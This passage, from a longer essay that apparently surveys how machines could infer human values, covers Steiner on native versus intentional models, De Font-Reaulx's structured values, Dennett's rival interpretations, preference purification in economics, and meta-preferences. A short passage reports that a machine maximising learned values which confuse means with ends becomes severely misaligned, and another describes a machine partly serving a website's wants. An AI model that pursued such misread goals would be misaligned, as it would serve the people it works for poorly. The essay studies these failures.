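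Asking Sam doesn't help either, because answers to questions are part of the policy, and the machine still has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Evidence about what happens inside a person's head could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who can either call Bob's bet or fold. She has a strong hand, but Bob looks very confident. She might call because she wants his money and, judging by her cards, expects to win. Or she might call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and, judging by his confidence, expects him to win. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning differs, so a detailed model of how she decides could reveal what she wants.

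Internal detail can supply evidence that behaviour lacks, but only if the observer can tell what the parts of the calculation stand for. In a program, a variable might be labelled as the chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so deciding which activity represents that chance also requires assumptions.

Another approach is to watch people in tasks where what they want is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that uses such tasks to estimate how people plan, for example a driving task where nobody wants to hit an obstacle. A machine can then use that estimate to infer what people want in tasks where this is unknown. This replaces a general assumption about human rationality with two more modest ones: that people in the first task wanted what the researchers thought they wanted, and that they plan the same way elsewhere. The second assumption is doubtful for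 someone like Alice, who might steer carefully round obstacles and still give in to doughnuts.

These limits also matter for economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward learned from people's stated preferences doesn't measure their welfare unless there is a reason to interpret it that way, even though optimising those preferences can produce useful behaviour.

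### Training a model only to predict

Including every detail that improves a machine's predictions might avoid the faults of a crude planner, but it isn't enough to identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows this, since their machine predicted perfectly and still couldn't determine what Sam wanted. Charlie Steiner, who posed the problem of capturing enough detail without losing beliefs and desires, gave further reasons why training for prediction does not produce an intentional model.

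Steiner distinguished two models that an AI would need. The first, which he called the AI's native ontology, is whatever model best predicts the world. It might describe people as cells, as patterns in data, or in terms that no human uses. The second is an intentional model, which describes people as wanting things. Developers need this separate model because the native ontology might not contain wants at all. But if they adjust the intentional model to predict as accurately as possible, they push it towards the native ontology.

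They could instead reward the model for predicting well with limited memory or time. This is closer to how Dennett justified the intentional stance, and it should discourage a model that describes people particle by particle. Steiner doubted that this would be enough. People's own psychological theories have changed over the centuries, so efficiency evidently doesn't single out one way of describing a mind. An AI with different limits from ours might find an efficient description of people that contains nothing we would recognise as a desire. Steiner concluded that the AI would need information from people about how they understand one another.

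Neural networks that predict how people play games offer some support for this argument, which is not itself an experimental result. In GameNet, strategic reasoning could end up in the part meant to model players who don't reason strategically, and the network's accuracy did not reveal this. Preventing it in ElementaryNet required restricting the model's structure, which did not reduce accuracy.

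Steiner also worried that the machine might attribute wants to the wrong thing. A common design assumes that the choices a machine observes come from a person, but many other things contribute to them. Mina's grocery orders depend on her, but also on a website that recommends biscuits, a colleague who sometimes uses her account, and a shop that replaces items it has run out of. The agent that best explains the orders may be a combination of all four, and a machine that served this agent's wants would be partly serving the website. A simple machine that can only model a person is less likely to make this error than a powerful one that can model the whole combination.

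A model with too little detail can lead a machine to wrong conclusions about what people want, even if everything in the model is clearly about desires. For example, a machine could treat people's survey answers as direct reports of what they value. But people find it hard to use a rating scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more to them than others. The machine would need to learn about this difficulty from evidence other than surveys, and include it in its model of how people's values lead to their answers.

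### Why abstraction is contagious

Suppose an AI has a detailed physical model of the office, and its developers add a rule that treats only Mina as an agent with beliefs and desires. The AI can now represent that she wants something, but not that she wants a biscuit, because its model describes the kitchen only as particles and has no concept of a biscuit.

In *The AI is the model*, Steiner summed this up as "abstraction is contagious". He gave the example of wanting to go to the gym. He doesn't want a particular arrangement of atoms, since the gym would still be the gym with different air in it and another coat of paint. To describe his wish, the AI needs concepts of a gym and of going to one at the same level of description as its concept of Steiner. He compared the result to what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an umwelt, the world as a particular creature models it. A tick's umwelt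 contains things to climb and warm-blooded animals, which it detects by smell and heat. To understand a person, an AI has to model the person's umwelt too.

The same applies to Mina's biscuit. It is something she can reach, share, run out of or regret eating, and what counts as a biscuit depends on her. If the shop has only oat bars, the machine can't work out from their chemistry whether she would accept one, because that depends on whether she wanted something sweet, something to go with her tea or an excuse to leave her desk.

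In principle, the AI could translate all of this back into physics by assigning a utility to every possible history of the world. It would need whole histories because people care about how things change and how long they last, not only about how things are at one moment. Steiner thought such a function would be far too large to build or use, so in practice the machine would have to keep consulting its abstract model of people while it planned. He therefore gave up hope of extracting a person's values as a separate object that engineers could plug into any planner.

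That conclusion is stronger than the argument for contagion requires. A hand-built model can keep the utility of a biscuit separate from the rule for choosing, as the examples with Mina do, if both use the same list of options. Steiner's point applies mainly to a machine that must handle situations nobody listed beforehand. Nobody can give such a machine a finished table of utilities, because somebody first has to decide which things in the new situations a person could want.

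### How values support one another

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a machine could infer what people want in these unlisted situations if it represented why people value things, and not just how much. People already make this kind of inference. Most people have never shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anybody can predict it, even about a stranger, because a scorpion threatens the stranger's health and people generally value their health.

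His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. An ordinary utility function can record that being vaccinated and being free of flu are both good for her. It can't record that she values the vaccine because it helps her to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx adds this link by calculating the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. The impact of o on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the expected value if o doesn't happen, both based on the person's own beliefs about the chances.

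Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it 0. She thinks that she has a 10% chance of flu without the vaccine and a 4% chance with it. The impact of the vaccine is then

(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

If a sore arm has a value of −2 for her, the vaccine is worth 4 overall. If a test then shows she is already immune, both chances fall to zero, the impact disappears, and the vaccine is worth −2. A machine that had stored only the number 4 would still book the appointment. One that treated the vaccine as rewarding in itself might keep booking more doses.

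When a machine learns from choices that partly reflect what people expect to happen later, it can confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically, in a simple example, that even slight confusion of this kind leads to severe misalignment when the machine maximises what it has learned.

De Font-Reaulx's structure also lets a machine reason from choices back to desires. If it sees Miriam choose the vaccine, it can infer that she probably wants to avoid flu, and so would value a warning that a colleague is ill. The structure adds a lot of detail to a bare utility function, but every addition is either a belief about what leads to what or another desire.

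The proposal still needs starting assumptions. Miriam might have had the vaccine because her employer insisted, in which case the machine's inference about flu would be wrong. De Font-Reaulx relies on information the machine already has about her other values and beliefs to make some explanations more probable than others. He also claims that neuroscience strongly supports the view that brains compute expected values, but Hayden and Niv's doubts about value signals in the brain make that support less secure. He reports no test of whether a machine with this structure predicts people's wants better than one without it.

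The structure also doesn't determine what a machine should do when someone's desire rests on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. A structured model can represent both the desire for a cigarette and the desire for health, and can calculate that the first would disappear if the person knew the facts, but this doesn't determine whether the machine should give them the cigarette.

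## Is there one right level of description, and who chooses it?

Two people who know someone well can disagree about what she wants and still both predict most of what she does. Dennett argued that in some such cases, no further fact makes either of them right. If so, anyone who builds a model of a person has to choose between descriptions, and the choice can affect how others treat her.

### Two accounts of Ella

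In Dennett's example, two people, again called Brown and Jones, interpret a woman named Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but each simplifies them differently, so their predictions sometimes differ. Suppose both predict the answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about her.

| Outcome | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 765 |
| Both wrong | 135 |
| Only Brown right | 50 |
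| Only Jones right | 50 |

Each man is right 815 times and treats his misses as noise. If the disagreements followed a pattern, for example if Brown was right whenever Ella was at work, a third interpreter could combine the two accounts and be right up to 865 times. Dennett was interested in cases with no such pattern, where neither man can improve his account by studying the other's successes.

One of the disagreements might matter enormously, because Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argued that if she does, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Jones can dismiss his wrong prediction as noise with as much justification as Brown had when he expected Ella to order steak and she chose lobster. The details of her last moments would favour Brown, but those details belong to the design or physical stance, and both men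 had agreed to ignore them in return for quick predictions. Dennett concluded that the two accounts could describe different but equally real patterns, and that an observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds.

The tally counts a prediction about Ella's death the same as one about her dinner, but a friend of hers would not. If misses are weighted by the harm they do, Brown's account is better. A friend who knew of the disagreement in advance would also have a strong reason to stop relying on either account and look for finer detail. So the two accounts are equally good only for someone who counts every prediction equally, and Dennett's practical grounds can matter much more than the phrase suggests.

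Dennett thought some interpretations were bad, and one sign of a bad one is that its defenders have to keep attributing odd beliefs to the person to save it. He also disagreed with the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that the patterns exist only in the eyes of the people who see them. Dennett pointed out that astrologers see elaborate patterns too, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

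### What would settle it?

The philosopher Donald Davidson agreed that rival interpretations can fit a person equally well, but he found this much less startling. Air at 0°C is also at 32°F, which doesn't make temperature unreal or either reading wrong. Similarly, different utility numbers can describe the same preferences, because the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary.

Dennett thought the analogy flawed because Brown and Jones can bet against each other, while people using two thermometers that differ only in their scales would have nothing to bet on. The two accounts of Mina and the soup vouchers fall in between, since they attribute different beliefs to her but no bet on her choices could decide between them.

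Fodor's view gives the observer the least choice. If beliefs are structures in the brain, as real as cells or viruses, then Ella's brain either contains the intention Brown attributes to her or doesn't, whatever is in the two men's records.

Davidson's view would gain support if a rule could convert every statement in Brown's account into one in Jones's without changing any prediction. To support Fodor's view, researchers would have to find a separate brain state for each belief and show that it has the effects the belief is supposed to have. Suppose they altered one state in Mina's brain, and she stopped going to the cupboard, stopped telling colleagues about the biscuits and put biscuits on her shopping list. It would be hard to deny that they had found her belief that there were biscuits in the cupboard. If every alteration instead changed many beliefs slightly, Fodor's view would look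 much less likely.

On Dennett's view, two accounts of a person could stay tied however much anyone learned about the person's behaviour, but such ties are hard to establish. If Brown were really right in 55% of the disagreements, it would take about 400 of them, or 4,000 predictions, before his lead was clearly more than luck. Dennett accepted that one account will often pull ahead as new cases arise, and claimed only that this might not always happen. He thought that Fodor and Churchland had both gone well beyond the evidence.

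He had also described two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. Economists face this problem when they try to say what is good for someone whose choices are inconsistent.

### The cafeteria

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there. She can't give customers what they would choose anyway, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein advised her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment.

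To follow this advice, the director has to know what a customer would judge best if the display had no influence. Thaler and Sunstein argued that people make bad decisions they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. She should therefore try to work out what each customer would choose without these limitations. Economists and philosophers call this preference purification. It is common in behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to measure people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent.

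Preference purification is attractive partly because some choices are plainly mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who criticize the approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept the example of households that buy energy from a supplier who charges more for exactly the same product. We can say that these customers would rather pay less without a theory of the mind. Purification is also attractive because it might help people without imposing someone else's values on them.

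In a simple model, purification would mean averaging out the effect of the display. Suppose that being at the front adds a fixed amount, d, to a dish's appeal, and that v is how much more a customer likes cake than fruit. Under the logit rule with a precision of 1, the log odds of choosing cake are v + d when the cake is at the front and v − d when the fruit is. The average of the two is v.

| Customer | Chooses cake when cake is at the front | Chooses cake when fruit is at the front | Estimate without the display effect |
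|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 90% | 40% | 71% |
| Joe | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Lena seems to have a preference to recover, since she leans towards cake on average across the two displays. Joe's v is zero, so the display accounts for everything the model can explain about his choices. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the front position distorts both choices equally. A director might instead think that prominent cake tempts people, while prominent fruit only reminds them of what they care about. She would then treat Joe's choices with the fruit at the front as his true preference and conclude that he wants fruit 80% of the time, which his choices could not disprove.

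### The agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell's lapses of attention and self-control prevent the agent from acting on them. They object that the method works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that psychology provides no evidence for one. They do not accuse economists of believing literally in this picture of a person.

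To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still find that this knowledge doesn't determine which is better overall, because no formula converts health into pleasure. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever dish is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he takes it. In that case, Joe's inconsistency does not result from faulty reasoning, and improving his reasoning would not remove it.

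The director would learn very little about Joe from a ranking that the imaginary SuperReasoner had invented, perhaps arbitrarily. SuperReasoner would have to invent one if, as someone might insist, a truly rational person always has a definite ranking.

Some defenders of purification may be thinking of the distinction Kahneman made famous between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. System 2 could be the agent and System 1 the shell. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mostly to help when automatic thinking runs into trouble. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

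They make a similar objection to a method that the economist Han Bleichrodt and colleagues designed for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier choices, then replaces the distorted probability weights with the true probabilities and removes the extra weight on losses. For Tversky and Kahneman's typical person, this correction would raise the value of a 90% chance of $25 from $16.99 to $22.18 and lower the value of a 10% chance of $25 from $3.70 to $1.83.

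The correction assumes that the weights are errors. Infante and colleagues object that people who have just heard the probabilities have no false belief to correct. They add that expected utility roughly describes what people choose, not how they reason, so a departure from it is not evidence of bad reasoning. This objection has some support from the experiments in which people stayed cautious about real risks after learning to recognise riskless options.

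### Replies to the critique

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned the claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology and that there is little evidence about them. In one example, Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought we could infer from this that Joe would really rather have fruit, without supposing that Joe has an inner agent who weighs everything up.

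This is how people ordinarily judge each other, and it uses much more evidence than a record of purchases. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in a reply also called *On the Econ within*, describe a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and also about small pleasures and occasionally being spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror and thinks about his waistline, but in the cafeteria he thinks about the cake, and he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy one. An observer who trusts only the regrets at the mirror has already favored one of Joe's points of view over the other.

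Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that researchers have no agreed way to do this. For some pairs of options, people choose one when asked to pick between them but put a higher price on the other when asked to value each separately, and neither procedure is obviously biased.

A more recent defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purified preferences can be the ones a person would have if her attitudes met certain standards of consistency, such as having no circular preferences. They don't have to come from a process inside her. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, because a standard can apply to people whether or not anything in them produces preferences that meet it. But consistency alone wouldn't help the director, because Joe would be consistent whether he always preferred cake or always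 preferred fruit.

The critics' case is strongest for customers like Joe and weaker for ones like Lena. By Dennett's standard, an inner agent need not be a thing in the head, as long as attributing its preferences to a person helps predict what they do. The director could check whether Lena still usually takes cake when she orders the day before, or when someone reads out the menu. If she does, "Lena prefers cake, but the display influences her" is a good description. If her choices change with every new arrangement, the preference is only an average of those choices.

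The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method that allows for both kinds of customer. The observer ignores choices made when something impaired people's attention or judgement, and ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree. Joe's don't agree on cake and fruit, so the method leaves them unranked. This reflects his choices accurately but gives the director no advice.

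Infante and colleagues would let the director use a tidied-up ranking of Joe's preferences as long as she did not claim to have found it in him. They compare this with a model of unemployment in which every worker has one home. A researcher who finds someone with two addresses has to pick one, but doesn't claim to have discovered where the person truly lives. However, the director's choice may change what Joe eats, while the researcher's doesn't affect where anyone lives. A director who imposes consistency on Joe's preferences is therefore partly responsible for what they turn out to be.

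### What does Masha value?

Joe wants different things in different places, but a person can also seem to want different things at one moment, depending on which part of her thinking the modeller describes. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) gives the imagined case of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely followed its laws, including the separation of meat and dairy. She is now an atheist and rejects those laws. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices fit a secular life. But when she plans her week, she still sets the Sabbath apart and counts days from sunset, and when she thinks about lunch, she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy.

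Most models of choice start with a list of options and ask how much the person values each one. Aronowitz points out that for everyday plans, people have to divide up the possibilities themselves, and that the division affects what they do. Suppose Masha can have any of four dishes, with these utilities:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | Lamb curry, 9 | Roast chicken, 3 |
| Dairy | Paneer curry, 7 | Cheese pasta, 7 |

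To save time, she picks the category with the higher average and then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 6 and dairy 7, so she eats a dairy dish worth 7. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 8 and mild 5, so she eats the lamb curry, worth 9. Her utilities are the same in both cases. A modeller who saw the first choice and assumed she had compared all four dishes would conclude that she doesn't much like lamb, or that she still avoids meat.

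According to Aronowitz, a model that includes only Masha's explicit values leaves out part of what she cares about. Her old values survive in her categories, so she is ambivalent and, in one sense, still cares about keeping meat and dairy apart. On the usual view, she should update her categories. Aronowitz thinks she could also become consistent by changing her explicit values to fit them.

Aronowitz considers the objection that categories merely reflect values. This would be true of a robot in a hedge maze whose designer gives it a goal, such as trimming the hedges or finding the way out, and then picks the simplified map that best serves that goal. People's categories have other origins. For example, French speakers who watched videos were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages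 describe motion. Aronowitz says no study seems to have tested whether people's former values persist in their present categories, although research on memory makes this plausible.

The comparison of languages supports the claim that categories don't simply follow from what a person currently wants. It is weaker evidence that categories contain values, since nobody would say that French speakers care more about changes of direction. Another of Aronowitz's examples has the same weakness. Hamza loves birds and always picks the option he thinks will help them most. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing and forgets that a visible coating matters much more for birds' safety. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he did this sort of thing consistently, but limited attention explains it just as well.

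A reminder could help tell these explanations apart. If Hamza chooses coated windows as soon as someone mentions the coating, he had overlooked it. Suppose Masha learns that asking her question keeps her from getting the dinner she would like best. If she readily stops asking, the question was probably only a habit. If she keeps asking, or feels she would lose something by stopping, a modeller has some reason to include the old value.

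Masha herself might object that she has left her religion, and that anyone who wants to cook for her should ignore how she happens to plan her meals.

### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays about machines that learn what people want, would take Masha's objection seriously. Whether a reluctant heroin addict wants heroin depends on how an observer models the addict, and two observers can disagree about this while accepting the same data. Steiner therefore thought the machine should learn how people want to be modelled. An addict who experiences the craving as an intrusion would want a model that treats it that way.

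Meta-preferences are people's opinions about their own preferences, including which desires they endorse, how to settle conflicts between desires, and how much detail a description of them should contain. Under Steiner's proposal, the machine would learn these from what people say and do, as it learns their other preferences, and use them to revise its model. Joe would then have a say in which of his choices count as mistakes, which the director decided in the cafeteria example.

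The proposal is circular, since the machine has to model Joe before it can find out how he wants to be modelled. The last essay in the series, *Goodhart*, admits this and calls it acceptable. A small calculation shows when it might be. Suppose a machine has two descriptions of Joe, one that fits him at the mirror and one that fits him in the cafeteria, and gives the mirror description a weight of x. Suppose also that under the mirror description he wants that weight to be 90%, and under the cafeteria description he wants it to be 30%. If the machine averages these wishes using its current weights, the new weight is

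0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x

Starting from 50%, the weight rises to 60%, then 66%, and gets ever closer to 75%. It also approaches 75% from any other starting point, so in this case the circle does no harm. But suppose that at the mirror Joe wants the machine to listen only to the mirror description, and in the cafeteria he wants it to listen only to the other. The new weight is then

1 × x + 0 × (1 − x) = x

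and the machine keeps whatever weight it started with. Whoever chose that weight has chosen what Joe wants.

Infante and colleagues had raised much the same difficulty in their reply to Hausman. An economist had privately suggested to them that an observer could ask Joe which situation best represents his true self. They answered that if Joe's views about what matters in life depend on where he is, his idea of his true self probably does too. Steiner likewise accepted that the machine's conclusions can depend on its starting point, and that it has to start with some assumptions, such as that people are the things whose values it should learn.

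Ordinary human judgement could be a starting point. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that the preferences we attribute to someone are an interpretation rather than a fact about the world, and that people instinctively interpret each other in much the same way. *Humans interpreting humans* adds that people's models of themselves closely resemble their models of others. Almost everyone would agree that a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry. Relying on such shared judgements would rule out many strange readings of a person, such as that Sam eats apples because he hates them. It would help less with Joe, because people may still disagree about cake.

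### When self-models conflict

Steiner pointed out that people use several models of themselves. When he says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, but when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of momentary sensations. He clearly shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar. But neither model alone contains a rule for trading off an evening of dancing against a spoonful of sugar, so the machine would have to learn from him how to weigh the two models.

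Preferences about preferences can also conflict. *Learning (meta-)preferences* retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. Many people would not want a new option to change their choice between the old ones in this way. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake can break the same rule and be happy to do so. Such a guest needs a further preference about when the rule applies, which might itself have exceptions. The essay assumes that these levels stop somewhere. In practice they probably do, because few people have opinions about their opinions about their preferences, but the highest opinion a person holds may not settle the conflict.

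Steiner recommended caution in conflicts that nobody can settle. Suppose a machine has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a machine that maximises the average will serve this meal instead of a familiar one that every model rates at 8. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models and avoid situations where the models' ratings differ wildly.

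This advice depends on Steiner's view that no single model is the true one. When reasonable models of a person disagree this much, he takes it as a sign that the idea of the person's preferences no longer applies. If instead one of the ten models were true, and each was equally likely to be, a 10% chance of a meal worth 1,000 would be well worth taking, at least for a machine that maximises expected utility.

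A reader objected that every option is sometimes unfamiliar, especially if people want machines to invent new technologies. A cautious machine would then have nothing safe to choose. Steiner also left practical problems unsolved, such as how to compare preferences that belong to different descriptions of the world and how to change a model in response to someone's opinion of it. His proposal is better as a standard for criticising a machine's model of a person than as instructions for building one. Joe or Masha could look at such a model and say that it misrepresents them, and the proposal gives a reason why the machine should take their objection into account.

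### People who write theories of people

Another reader questioned whether the choice of description is as open as Steiner suggested. People write books about control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats, which they would not do if they merely responded to stimuli. So a model good enough to predict such books, or Steiner's own essay comparing people to thermostats, would have to treat at least some people as agents. The reader added that anyone who builds a machine to serve human wants already assumes that at least some people have wants.

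Steiner replied that a detailed physical model could predict the essay without attributing any desires. The reader agreed, given enough computing power, but answered that no human could use physics to predict that people would invent physics. The reader's claim is therefore about models small enough for people to use, and the reader offered it only as speculation. Steiner wasn't sure it held even for those models, since a complicated enough flowchart might predict the same writing, as might the model he had suggested in which no single part represents a want.

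The reply is persuasive, because a person nearly always has to ask what an author believes and is trying to show in order to guess what the author will argue next. But it supports only the use of some intentional description. It doesn't help choose between the rival descriptions of Ella, Joe and Masha, which all treat them as people who want something.
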